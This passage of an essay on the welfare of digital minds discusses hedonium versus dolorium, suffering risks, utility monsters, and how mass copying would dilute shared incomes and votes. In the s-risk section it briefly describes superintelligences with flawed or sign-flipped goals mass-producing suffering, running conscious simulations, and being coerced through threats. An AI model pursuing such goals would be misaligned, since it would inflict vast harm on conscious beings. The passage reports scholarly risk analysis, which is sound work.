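|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 53% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 99% |

If k is small, the workers have most of the welfare unless pleasure minds get a large share of the computers. The two groups have equal welfare when k = (1 − f) / f, which is 99 if f is 1%. If f is zero, because nobody wants pleasure minds or growth-seekers have outcompeted everyone who does, the workers have all the welfare no matter how high k is.

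Nobody knows how large k is. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on whether the best uses of resources are more than a thousand times better than other likely ones. In one survey it cites, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and some gave much higher ratios. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. If "a few seconds" means five, that trade implies the bliss was about 60 million times as good as ordinary life, which is hard to take literally.

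Other evidence suggests smaller differences. Perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasant feelings follow a similar pattern. *Beyond Existential Risk* also asks readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten years seems to think that the best possible experience is less than 1,200 times as good as the best human ones, though we may just be bad at imagining such an experience.

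These comparisons are about how good an experience is, but k also depends on how much computing the experience needs. If a pleasure mind feels ten times as good as a worker and needs a hundredth of the computing, k is 1,000. Bare reward circuits could make k very large without any feeling beyond human experience, but k is zero if they aren't conscious.

Suffering workers would make the percentages misleading, because a total can't be divided into ordinary shares when part of it is negative. Suppose each unit of worker computing has a welfare of −w, where 1 is the welfare a happy worker would have had. The total is then

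fk − (1 − f)w.

With f = 1%, k = 1,000 and w = 1, the total is about +9. If the workers suffer eleven times as intensely, the total falls to about −0.9, even though the pleasure minds feel as good as before. If k is only 10, ordinary unhappiness among the workers makes the total negative.

Greenblatt thinks minds created deliberately for their value will have the vast majority of the welfare. He expects only a tiny part of computing to go towards production, and only some of that to be conscious, which would make the workers' share smaller than the formula implies. Suppose pleasure minds use 1% of the computers, conscious workers use another 1%, and the remaining 98% run nothing conscious. The pleasure minds then have 91% of the welfare even if k is only 10.

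Shulman's early arguments support the same conclusion. A settlement probe needs fuel, engines and protection against meteorites, which leaves little room for computing. He argued that even if the software controlling such probes felt as bad as possible, this would probably not change the overall balance much, since far more resources would eventually go to minds created for their own sake.

Greenblatt at first misread Barnett as defending the opposite view. Barnett had written that economic efficiency would largely determine whether AIs were conscious, but he later explained that this was an account of how AIs would come to be conscious, not a claim that most of the value would come from their labour. He expects much of the value to come from consumption, including the happiness people and AIs arrange for themselves. Minds that arrange their own happiness don't fit neatly into either group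 in the formula, since an emulation on permanent holiday may be neither working nor somebody else's pleasure mind.

The case that workers would have most of the digital welfare is strongest in Bostrom's drudgery scenario, where competition has removed everything but labour. Some people who worry about digital minds think either workers or minds made for pleasure could have the larger share, depending on which values become permanent and whether consciousness makes minds more useful. The balance could also change over time. If owners use their resources for settlement first and pleasure later, workers might have most of the digital welfare for a very long time.

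Even on Greenblatt's view, there could be a huge number of workers. If a star can run 10^25 minds and only 1% of its computing goes to conscious labour, it could still run 10^23 working minds whose lives could go well or badly.

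## Whether pleasure is as easy to produce as pain

Suffering on a star's computers could come from unhappy workers, but someone might also build dolorium, hardware designed to produce pain. Dolorium could do far more harm than a discontented workforce. How much harm depends partly on how much pain it could produce per unit of energy, compared with the pleasure hedonium could produce with the same energy.

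### The symmetry argument

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman uses H for the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule and D for the pain that dolorium yields per joule. He expects by default that H = D.

Shulman thinks the evolutionary reasons for animals to feel pain more strongly than pleasure are irrelevant to hedonium and dolorium. Neither has to guide an animal's behavior, so a designer can make the pleasure in hedonium or the pain in dolorium as intense as possible. A feeling may also need links to memory, decision-making and conscious reflection, but pleasure and pain should need these links about equally.

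Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, compares pleasure and pain component by component and finds a rough match. Pain makes an animal less likely to repeat an action and prompts plans to stop the feeling, while pleasure does the opposite. Both take over attention and leave strong memories. For most of these components, a programmer could convert between the pain and pleasure versions by flipping a sign. The hormones and bodily changes involved match less closely, but they are probably not what makes pain bad.

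The claim that H = D is about how much pleasure or pain is produced per joule, not how intense it is, as the philosopher Knutsson (2017) points out in a reply to Shulman. Suppose a joule of hedonium gives a million minds one unit of pleasure each, while a joule of dolorium gives ten minds 100,000 units of pain each. Both yield a million units, so H = D, even though the pain is 100,000 times as intense as the pleasure. We also can't infer from H = D how much hedonium or dolorium anyone will build, or whether a unit of pain matters more than a unit of pleasure.

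The argument also supports equal ease only as a default assumption. It removes one reason to think that pain is easier to produce than pleasure, but it doesn't show that the two are equally easy. D could still turn out to be ten times H, or a tenth of it.

### Whether pleasure and pain have comparable units

Knutsson's main objection is that nobody has explained what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He asks us to imagine someone who wants to know whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. We could call a unit of fear a "fearon" and a unit of pride a "pridon", but we still wouldn't know how to count them, so we couldn't say which takes more joules to produce.

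One proposed measure counts just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a feeling that someone can detect. This might work for a person reporting moderate pains in a laboratory. But an engineer could build a machine that passes through a huge number of barely distinguishable grades of discomfort without ever suffering much. The machine might be excellent dolorium by this measure, but Knutsson suggests that some of us may see this as cheating.

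Pleasure and pain may be more alike than fear and pride. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends "dimensionalism", the view that they are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. If so, subtracting pain from pleasure at least makes sense, but we would still need to find the zero point. Tomasik describes a simple learning program that receives rewards between 0 and 1. If the zero point is 0.5, a reward of 0.7 counts as a small pleasure and cancels a reward of 0.3. If it is 1, every lower reward counts as suffering. A bare reward circuit held at 0.9 would be blissful with the zero point at 0.5 and slightly miserable with it at 1, and we can't tell from the program which is right.

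Shulman suggests measuring pleasure and pain by the choices minds make between them and by how much neural machinery each involves. Knutsson asks how existing data of either kind could support H = D, the claim that pleasure is as easy to produce as pain. The choices we can observe come from humans and other animals, whose feelings evolution has skewed, as Shulman argues. To use neuron counts, we would first have to know that two groups of neurons were producing equal amounts of pleasure and pain.

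Using choices to define the units can also lead to double counting. Suppose someone thinks a minute of agony matters as much as 100 minutes of bliss. They could say that the agony contains 100 times as many units as a minute of bliss, or that it contains the same number of units and each matters 100 times as much. If they apply both factors of 100, they treat the agony as 10,000 times as important as a minute of bliss, instead of 100 times.

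Knutsson also notes that H and D leave out the resources needed to design the hardware and its software. Dolorium might be easier to invent even if the finished products were equally efficient. This hardly matters for a civilisation that plans to run 10^25 copies of a design, since it has to create the design only once. It matters more for someone with few resources who wants to cause pain, or for a careless engineer who ends up with whatever strong feeling a design first produces.

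### Whether good states need more order

In the comments on Shulman's post, the writer Gwern argued on physical grounds that pain should be easier to produce than pleasure. Far more arrangements of a body are deadly than healthy. Stimulating nerves in the skin easily causes horrific pain, while intense pleasure is hard to cause by any method. If pleasure requires order and pain results when order breaks down, pleasure should take more energy to create and maintain.

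Shulman replied that pain goes with disorder because evolution attached it to damage, and a damaged body is less orderly than a working one. An artificial mind doesn't have to be built the same way. Evolution also helps explain why pain is easy to cause. Severe heat or pressure at one spot is a reliable sign of harm, so a nerve can connect it to pain fairly directly, but no single spot on the body can detect that life is going well.

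Gwern answered that some minds have goals for the outside world and accurate information about it. Satisfying a mind that wants a flourishing galaxy requires making the galaxy flourish. This is a good point about worker minds, and it also matters if well-being consists in getting what we want. But it does little to show that hedonium is hard to produce, because a pleasure mind need not want anything beyond its own experience. Extreme agony in a computer would also need precisely arranged circuits, since a random heap of parts presumably feels nothing.

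### Whether pleasure is only the absence of need

A more radical objection is that pleasure has no positive value for H to measure. Epicurus held that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure, and many Buddhists hold something similar. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) quotes Gloor's version, tranquilism. On this view, ordinary life is full of small discomforts, such as thirst, boredom, tight shoes and worry. Intense pleasure makes us forget them, and we mistake the relief for something good in itself. Someone absorbed in music or deep meditation may feel no intense pleasure, but nothing bothers them, and according to Gloor their state is already perfect.

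Knutsson (2022) defends the related idea that being undisturbed is the "hedonic ceiling", meaning that no experience is better than one in which nothing is wrong. If that is right, H is zero, the best hedonium would be no better than a computer running no minds, and a future built for pleasure would be neutral at best.

The obvious reply is that a contented person can hear a wonderful joke and feel better than before, without having needed to laugh. Defenders can say that the person was not completely undisturbed. The Center for Reducing Suffering, an organisation that argues for giving priority to suffering, considers it plausible that people are rarely if ever completely undisturbed while awake. This answer makes the view hard to test, because any improvement on calm can be counted as evidence that the calm was imperfect.

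Some evidence comes from people with unusual experience of bliss. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* cites Roger Thisdell, a meditator who reports many intensely blissful states and still concludes that pleasure "as a positive" does not exist. However, he can compare only states that a human brain can produce, and other people describe bliss as good in itself.

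### The balance of pleasure and pain

If pleasure does have positive value, we can write the balance as

V = hH − wdD,

where h is the expected amount of hedonium and d the expected amount of dolorium, both measured by the energy they use. The weight w is how much more a unit of pain matters than a unit of pleasure. A classical utilitarian, who gives them equal importance, sets w at 1. V is positive as long as

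w < (h / d) × (H / D).

Suppose a civilisation makes a hundred times as much hedonium as dolorium, and H = D. V is then positive as long as w is below 100. If the same resources produce ten times as much pain as pleasure, so that D = 10H, the limit falls to 10. The table gives the limit on w in other cases.

| Hedonium compared with dolorium | Pain costs the same | Pain is ten times cheaper | Pain is a hundred times cheaper |
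|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 times as much | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

If H = D, a classical utilitarian needs only somewhat more hedonium than dolorium for the future to be good on balance. Shulman thinks weak benevolence could be enough to produce that surplus, or even a few agents who love pleasure and turn themselves into hedonium.

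Because h and d are expected amounts, a small chance of a terrible future counts too. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 100 units of hedonium, a 1% chance of 100 units of dolorium, and a 9% chance of neither. Then h is 90, d is 1, and the limit on w is 90 if H = D. Someone with a w of 200 would think it better to have no such future, even though the chance of any dolorium is only 1%.

Althaus separates the same two judgements in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*. A person's "N-ratio" is how much more important they think it is to reduce bad things than to increase good ones, and corresponds to w. Their "E-ratio" is how much more good than bad they expect, and corresponds to hH/dD. The more the E-ratio exceeds the N-ratio, the better the future looks to that person. Two people who disagree about whether the future is worth having may therefore share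 values and differ only in their forecasts.

Althaus proposes estimating N-ratios by asking people how many happy inhabitants a utopia would need before they would choose to create it, if it also contained 100 people in extreme suffering. If someone answers 10,000, each suffering person counts for as much as 100 happy ones. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues found in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022) that ordinary people give suffering more weight than happiness. But the weight may depend on the kind of suffering. Althaus imagines Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for one hour of flourishing.

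The formula also yields a much more favorable result for hedonists than for others. Althaus notes that many people would see no value in computer programs that feel bliss, while most value systems treat suffering as one of the worst things. For someone who thinks bliss without a life is worthless but agony without a life is bad, H is zero and D is positive, so V is negative whenever any dolorium is likely, however small w is.

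### Where the pain would come from

A future meant for pleasure could still contain much pain, even though few people want pain for its own sake. Sotala and Gloor study "suffering risks", or s-risks, which are risks of severe suffering far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They distinguish three kinds of outcome.

In an astronomical suffering outcome, only a fraction of the population may be in hellish conditions, but the population is so large that their suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. If one in a million of the 10^25 minds around a star were in agony, that would be 10^19 minds, even though the other 99.9999% were fine. In a net suffering outcome, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones among everyone who will ever live.

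Sotala and Gloor expect classical utilitarians to tolerate the first two outcomes if greater happiness were impossible without them, but never the third. This is only roughly right, because counting lives ignores how intense the feelings are. Three mildly unhappy minds and one ecstatic mind count as a net suffering outcome, even though their total pleasure could be greater than their total pain.

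Some of the suffering could arise without a superintelligence in charge. Competition might favour anxious workers. Sotala and Gloor add that many things have to go right for a mind to be happy, while a single fault can make it miserable. Cruelty could also cause suffering. Many people want criminals to suffer, and a society with the right technology could keep a criminal alive and in torment forever. Others might keep simulated victims for entertainment.

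A superintelligence could prevent all this, but it could also cause suffering in three ways. It might build its workers out of suffering subroutines. It might commit mind crime by running conscious simulations for research, for example by repeating the evolution of life on Earth, including the pain of every animal. Or its makers might get its goals almost right, a failure Bostrom calls "flawed realization".

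A goal of maximising pleasure doesn't rule out suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. An AI that took this literally might send out settlement robots that suffer, because spending a year redesigning them would lose about 3 × 10^21 potential lives. Letting everyone do as they liked might not prevent suffering either. If ten billion people each received a galaxy with no rules, and one in a million used it for torture, torture would take place in 10,000 galaxies.

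Flawed realization is especially dangerous for a builder of hedonium. A small error, such as a flipped sign, can make an AI minimise the measure of value it was meant to maximise. If H = D, an AI that could fill a galaxy with pleasure could, after such an error, fill it with pain just as efficiently. Sotala and Gloor discuss a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to never give an AI a complete representation of human values, so that reversing its goal wouldn't pick out anything worse than death. This proposal would be hard to apply to an AI that makes hedonium, because its goal is a measure of how pleasant experiences are, and agony is at the low end of that measure.

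Most of these sources would produce ordinary suffering, not dolorium. Competition and research simulations cause pain as a by-product, so they would probably produce much less of it per joule than D implies. Reversed goals, deliberate cruelty and threats come closer to dolorium.

### Threats against those who care

Suppose one civilisation fills its stars with hedonium, and a rival threatens to build dolorium unless it gets some of those stars. The threat works only against someone who cares about pain, and it works better the more they care. If H = D, turning one star into dolorium would be as bad as losing w stars of hedonium. A classical utilitarian would give up at most one star to prevent this, but someone with a w of 50 might give up 50.

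A commenter on Shulman's post who used the name Hedonic Treader concluded that the amounts of hedonium and dolorium would rise together. If nobody powerful cares about pleasure, few will make hedonium, and dolorium is useless as a threat. If powerful groups want hedonium, their rivals have a reason to threaten them with dolorium. Suppose threats lead to t units of dolorium for every unit of hedonium, so that d = th. The balance becomes

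V = hH − w(th)D = h(H − wtD).

Making more hedonium then makes a good future better or a bad future worse, but no longer changes whether the future is good. If H = D and t is 1%, V is positive only when w is below 100, regardless of h. For someone with a w of 200, doubling the hedonium makes the future twice as bad.

Hedonic Treader also thought that growth-seekers might outcompete the makers of hedonium and dolorium, leaving very little of either. In that case the two might not dominate total welfare, and the feelings of ordinary workers would matter more.

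Shulman asked in reply whether threats of extreme pain would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. A rival could offer to build hedonium in return for something it wanted, and both sides would gain. But threats may be more tempting, because they use resources only when they fail, whereas a promise has to be kept every time it succeeds. The amount of dolorium therefore depends on how often threats fail and how often rivals then carry them out.

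A civilisation that could convince everyone it would never give in to threats to cause pain would leave its rivals little to gain by making them. But if a rival tested it, it would have to let the pain happen. Sotala and Gloor recommend game-theory research on this problem. They also warn against giving an AI the simple backup goal of reducing suffering, because other superintelligences could then create suffering to control it.

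### The case for giving pain more weight

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. One reason for such a view is that a mind in agony urgently needs help, while nobody needs a new blissful mind to be created. Tomasik imagines a button that would create one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the torture and the bliss about equally intense. He finds it obvious that we shouldn't press it.

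Many people would refuse to press a button that creates two units of pleasure and one unit of pain. Their refusal implies only that they give a unit of pain at least twice the weight of a unit of pleasure (w ≥ 2). If w is 2, a future with a hundred times more hedonium than dolorium would still be good, assuming that hedonium produces as much pleasure as the same amount of dolorium produces pain (H = D).

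A stronger argument concerns pain so bad that the victim would give up anything to make it stop. Pleasure the same person feels later never reaches them in that moment. Tomasik suggests that happiness can outweigh a pain only if the sufferer, while in pain, would agree to continue for the happiness that follows. For pains beyond this threshold, no finite w is high enough. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that any such threshold makes a slightly worse pain infinitely more important. Tomasik answers that his threshold isn't arbitrary, because it lies where the sufferer would switch from choosing to continue to choosing to stop.

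Tomasik also describes the reverse of his argument, in which someone in extreme bliss might accept any amount of later suffering to make the bliss last a little longer. If a person's judgment in the moment settles the question, it isn't clear why a judgment made in agony should count and one made in bliss should not. Tomasik says he sides with the judgment made in agony because of his moral intuitions, and that there is no right answer.

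Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, reaches a similar threshold without relying on consent. He distinguishes "tortured" lives of terrible agony from "lousy" lives that are only just not worth living. His first premise is that any number of wonderful lives can be outweighed by enough lousy ones, so that adding them all is worse than adding nobody. His second is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy ones.

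He shows from the second premise that even one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives. If one tortured life were no worse than some number k of lousy lives, then n tortured lives would be no worse than n times k lousy lives, for any n, which contradicts the premise.

Suppose we add a trillion wonderful lives and enough lousy ones to make the result worse than adding nobody. Replacing all the lousy lives with one tortured life makes the result worse still. So a trillion wonderful lives, or any larger number, can't make up for one tortured life. The proof assumes that we can always compare two populations, that the ranking is consistent, and that people whose lives are the same in both populations don't affect it. Mogensen thinks rejecting these assumptions would not help much.

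### The classical utilitarian answer

A classical utilitarian rejects Mogensen's second premise. If a tortured life scores −1,000,000 and a lousy life scores −1, ten billion tortured lives total −10^16, so more than 10^16 lousy lives would be worse. Many people find this hard to believe. But the alternative is also hard to accept, because if one tortured life outweighs everything good, it would apparently be better for all conscious life to end than for one more such life to occur. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 future people, and it would be remarkable if none of them were tortured. He doesn't endorse the conclusion of his proof, and he notes that someone who did could set the threshold at a pain so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever feel it.

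Another way to block the proof is to deny that enough lousy lives can always outweigh wonderful ones. Some lives might contain goods so important that they justify any number of lives just below the neutral level. But this view departs from classical utilitarianism, which adds all welfare on one scale.

Shulman argues that evolution has skewed these intuitions. He says people know what terrible pain is like, but nobody has felt pleasure of comparable strength, so we underrate it. He expects that someone who had experienced both extremes would give pain less weight relative to pleasure. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that most of us haven't felt the worst possible pain either. It adds that evolution also gave us a strong attachment to existence, which could make us too willing to accept suffering for the sake of more life. Some people also report giving pain extra weight when they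 compare mild pains with stronger pleasures they have felt, which Shulman's explanation doesn't easily account for.

Examples in which happiness depends on torture are hard to interpret too. In Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, a city's joy depends on the misery of one imprisoned child, and some citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because the city is wronging the child. He then imagines that the child is in a distant country and that the child's misery no longer sustains the city's happiness, but any rescue would end that happiness. In this case, he no longer feels that the happiness fails to justify letting the suffering continue.

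The extinction objection to negative utilitarianism also applies to classical utilitarianism, which seems to favour replacing everyone alive with hedonium. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts that many common objections to it have counterparts against the classical version.

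People with very different weights can still agree on some plans. If a civilisation could cut its dolorium to a tenth without making less hedonium, the limit on w would rise from 100 to 1,000 when H = D. A classical utilitarian would consider this a small improvement, and someone with a w of 500 would consider it a very large one. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures like this, which reduce the risk of suffering without increasing the risk of extinction, before arguing about how to trade one risk against the other.

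## How to share resources between people and minds that benefit more

Nozick invented the utility monster as an objection to utilitarianism. If the monster gets ten units of well-being from any meal that would give a human one, a utilitarian who wants the largest total has to keep feeding it, even if everybody else starves. Parfit's example of millions of ordinary lives raises the same problem, because a million beings who each gain one unit together have as strong a claim as one being that gains a million.

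Simulated minds could easily be numerous enough to have a stronger combined claim to resources than people, even if none of them were happier than a human. In Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical example, the energy for one month of human life provides 120 months of digital life. David Mathers complains in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* that their paper gives little evidence that digital minds would need fewer resources to stay alive. The example would be roughly right for Bostrom's star-powered computers, which would run each mind on about 40 watts. The average person today uses about 2,500 watts, or roughly 60 times as much, counting heating, transport and industry.

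It is less clear that a single mind could be a monster. Mathers suspects that every conscious being's most intense pleasure is equally intense, because this follows from one of the best ways of comparing feelings across minds. A commenter replied that engineers could copy a human brain and strengthen its feelings step by step. The commenter also objected that we can't always treat both extremes as equal across people. If one person's worst pain is 20 times as intense as her greatest pleasure, and another person's is 40 times, then setting their greatest pleasures equal makes their worst pains unequal. Mathers conceded that this probably defeats the simple version of his idea. Even if he is right about intensity, copying minds cheaply would still produce Parfit's crowd.

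The problem remains even if we reject utilitarianism. A state might refuse to take anyone's property to give to a utility monster but still pay benefits to people in need. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have the strongest claim to those benefits and to natural resources.

Whether we should create such minds is a separate question from what we would owe them once they existed. A couple who can't feed ten children may have a good reason not to have them, but that reason doesn't excuse letting the children starve after they are born.

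### Whether to create them

A total utilitarian has a simple reason to create super-beneficiaries: their lives would add more to total welfare than human lives would with the same resources. *digital minds are most of what matters* adds an argument based on numbers, citing an estimate of about 10^58 future digital minds. Even someone who gave digital minds only a one in a thousand chance of being possible would expect 10^55 of them on average, far more than the number of biological humans who could ever live. But this is a reason to create them only if adding happy minds makes the world better.

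Many people doubt that we have a duty to create super-beneficiaries, minds that benefit more from resources than people do. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan was that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. On a strict person-affecting view, a super-beneficiary we never create isn't missing anything, so we have no duty to create it, and we have a duty not to if creating it would make existing people worse off.

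The strict view protects fewer humans than it seems to. Suppose engineers create billions of super-beneficiaries in 2100, and humans born in 2150 are poorer as a result. Such a large change would affect who meets whom and when they have children, so almost nobody born in 2150 would have existed without it. They therefore can't complain that it made them worse off. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the strict view similarly gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and they expect most people to reject the view because of this.

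Mathers thinks this objection is hasty. The climate example counts against the claim that an act is good only if it is better for somebody, but not against the claim that creating happy people is neutral. Someone could want to protect whoever lives in 2150 from floods without wanting more people to live then.

A softer view counts a month of life for an existing human more than an equally good month for a new digital mind. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, moving the energy from the human to the digital minds is still an improvement if the human's month counts less than 120 times as much. Counting it ten times as much would therefore not be enough to protect existing people.

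Another position is that we must not create miserable beings but have no duty to create happy ones. This fits how most people think about having children, but it has a strange result for large populations. It would be wrong to create a million ecstatic minds and one miserable one, because only the miserable one counts. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong for humanity to go on having children, since some of them will have terrible lives.

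Shulman and Bostrom mention a version that avoids this by requiring us only to keep the future's total well-being from falling below zero. If one mind's life will have a well-being of −100, ten new lives at +10 each make up for it, and we have no duty to create an eleventh. Someone who holds this view and expects a lot of misery would have a strong reason to create super-beneficiaries.

People who are unsure which of these views is right might still lean towards creating happy minds. Mathers and Arb (2022) explain in *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* that some reasonable views count this as good and others as neutral, so on balance there is some reason to do it. But this reasoning holds only if creating them doesn't make anyone else worse off.

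How strong that reason is depends on how we handle the uncertainty. If we multiply each view's stakes by its probability, even a 1% chance that total utilitarianism is right could require us to spend everything on super-beneficiaries, because the stakes under that view are so large. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that we should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if we think super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of them.

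### Whether creating them would harm humanity

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks we have a reason not to create beings whose claims would override ours. His *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2012) is mainly about humans who enhance their own minds and become "post-persons", with higher moral status than ordinary people. Shulman and Bostrom call any being with superhuman status a "super-patient". A super-patient's well-being counts for more than ours, whereas a super-beneficiary gets more well-being from the same resources. If a super-patient had three times our status, its headache might matter three times as much as an equally painful human one.

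The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that a status above ours is possible, because he treats personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do and answer for it has passed it, and reasoning better doesn't make them matter more. Agar replies that there could be another threshold further up. Similarly, a language school puts students with moderately different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but a student who improves enough moves to the advanced class. He adds that we couldn't describe the kind of thinking that earns the higher status, because anyone who really understood it could do it. This explains why nobody has described such a status, but it also makes Agar's claim hard to check.

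Agar argues that if post-persons existed, they could be justified in sacrificing us for their benefit, perhaps in lethal medical experiments. He calls them "morally needy" because their needs would take precedence over ours. We have no obligation to create them, so we can avoid these demands by not creating them.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but doubts that creating them would be wrong. Agar predicts that post-persons would make us worse off, just as monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist. But humans often mistreat monkeys, while Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us only in morally justified ways. If morality required them to compensate us, we might not be worse off overall.

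Post-persons could compensate everyone in advance for the risk of dying in an experiment, though nobody can compensate the victims afterward. Suppose post-persons' medicine gives each human 100 more years of life instead of 50, and each human has a 1% chance of dying early in an experiment. Even if the victims die at once, people can expect an average of 99 more years. Many would still object to the experiments, but they could hardly say that the arrival of post-persons had shortened their lives on average.

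Douglas also argues that the good in post-persons' lives could outweigh uncompensated harms to us. He imagines a godlike observer who can add humans to a world that already has every other animal. The other animals would suffer as a result, but many of the humans would have rich lives, and it isn't clear that adding them would be wrong. Someone with a strict person-affecting view could answer that the observer shouldn't add the humans. Douglas's other example, in which existing people become post-persons and keep their identities, is harder for that person to dismiss because the change would benefit people who already exist.

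Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, also grants that a higher status is possible. He questions Agar's claim that the harm is so bad that we must try to prevent it even if it is only moderately probable.

Agar's argument is weaker against super-beneficiaries with the same moral status as ours. On most non-utilitarian views, nobody may kill one person just because another would benefit enormously. These super-beneficiaries would still compete with us for public money.

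### An equal income under rapid copying

Suppose a country has 10 million people and spends $30 billion a month on an equal basic income, or $3,000 each. A human needs $1,200 a month to survive. If the ratio in Shulman and Bostrom's example holds, a digital mind needs a 120th of that, or $10. One digital mind starts copying itself, its copies do the same, and their number doubles every week.

| Weeks of copying | Digital minds | Equal monthly income |
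|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $3,000 |
| 20 | 1 million | $2,715 |
| 24 | 17 million | $1,120 |
| 28 | 268 million | $108 |
| 31 | 2.1 billion | $14 |

Humans can no longer live on the income after 24 weeks, but the digital minds can keep multiplying until it falls to $10. Taxing their wages would not help much if competition had already driven wages down to the cost of the hardware.

Mathers objects that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. A government could pay humans more because they need more. This is a good reply to the claim that fairness would force human incomes below subsistence, but it doesn't stop the copying. Paying every human $1,200 costs $12 billion a month, which leaves $18 billion to support 1.8 billion digital minds at $10 each. The copies pass that number in week 31, so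 paying by need gives the humans only about seven more weeks.

Once there is not enough money for everyone, a government that tries to save as many lives as possible would stop paying the humans, because $1,200 keeps either one human or 120 digital minds alive for a month.

The guarantee can survive if the law limits who may create minds that depend on it. For example, Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring creators to pay in advance by posting a bond. At 2% annual interest, a $6,000 bond would yield $10 a month indefinitely. They note that human population growth might force a similar limit on any welfare state in the very long run, but digital minds would make it necessary almost immediately.

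### Equal votes under rapid copying

Votes are even easier to multiply than incomes, because a voter only has to exist on election day. If running a digital mind costs $10 a month, a day costs about 33 cents. Someone could outvote the country's 10 million humans by running slightly more than 10 million copies for one day, at a cost of about $3.3 million. The winners could then change the basic income, the property laws and the rules about copying.

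Making copies share their creator's vote would stop anyone from gaining votes by making copies. But suppose someone makes 10 million copies, and over the next fifty years some of them find different jobs, make different friends and come to disagree about politics. It seems unfair for each of them to still have only a ten-millionth of a vote when a human neighbour has a whole one.

The law could give each copy a full vote after 18 years, as many countries do for children. If those were subjective years, a copy running at a thousand times human speed would qualify in under a week. Counting calendar years would prevent this, but someone could still swing an election by paying for enough copies 18 years ahead.

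Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to limit the political power of copies that someone mass-produced illegally, even if those copies have the same moral status as other minds. Otherwise people would have a reason to break the law. But the copies would then lose political power because of a crime their maker committed.

A constitution could reserve half of all votes for humans. That would protect humans but abandon equal voting, so it would need a justification other than prejudice against machines.

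### Whether being human should count

Bostrom and Shulman propose two principles against such prejudice. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination applies the same rule to how they came into existence. Under both principles, an emulation that thinks and feels exactly like its human original has the same moral status, even though it runs on silicon and a technician started it.

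Mathers points out that the first principle is weaker than its name suggests. Someone who believes only biological neurons can produce consciousness can accept the principle and still deny that any digital mind has interests. The principle rules out dismissing a conscious mind because of its material, but leaves open which materials can produce consciousness.

Bostrom and Shulman also list possible exceptions. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's status, so a pet might have higher status than a wild animal with the same abilities. Kagan, who argues that status comes in degrees, thinks it can depend on what a being could easily have been. On his view, a severely cognitively disabled human has higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the process that produced the human could easily have produced someone with typical human abilities.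 Either idea might give a human higher status than a digital mind with the same inner life, but a digital mind with close human friends would also benefit from Warren's exception.

Equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. We might give a life-saving drug to a younger patient who will gain more years from it, and parents may do more for their own children than for a stranger's. Special regard for humans could be like parents' regard for their children. Governments generally spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, and the philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty to our own species. People who feel this loyalty needn't think humans are better than digital minds, just as parents needn't think their children matter more than everyone else's.

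Singer rejects this kind of loyalty. The economist Tyler Cowen asked him about aliens who might do away with us and live more happily on Earth than we do, and said he knew of no utilitarian who would fight on the aliens' side. Singer replied that he would.

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. People have often appealed to loyalty towards their own kind to justify oppressing others. A less troubling principle would favour those who share our communities and daily lives, but it would give a simulated assistant we work with every day a better claim than a human stranger on the other side of the world.

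According to some theories of justice, a fair division is the one that humans and digital minds would agree to by bargaining. Humans could then be entitled to most of the resources while they hold most of the power, but digital minds would be entitled to most of them if they became more powerful.

A more modest defence is that humans are a minority with expensive needs. Most people think it is fine for a society to pay the high costs of supporting elderly and disabled people, and Shulman and Bostrom add the examples of white rhinos and the British royal family. A society can support the royal family without believing that it has a higher moral status. This argument supports a guaranteed minimum for humans but not a large share of the universe.

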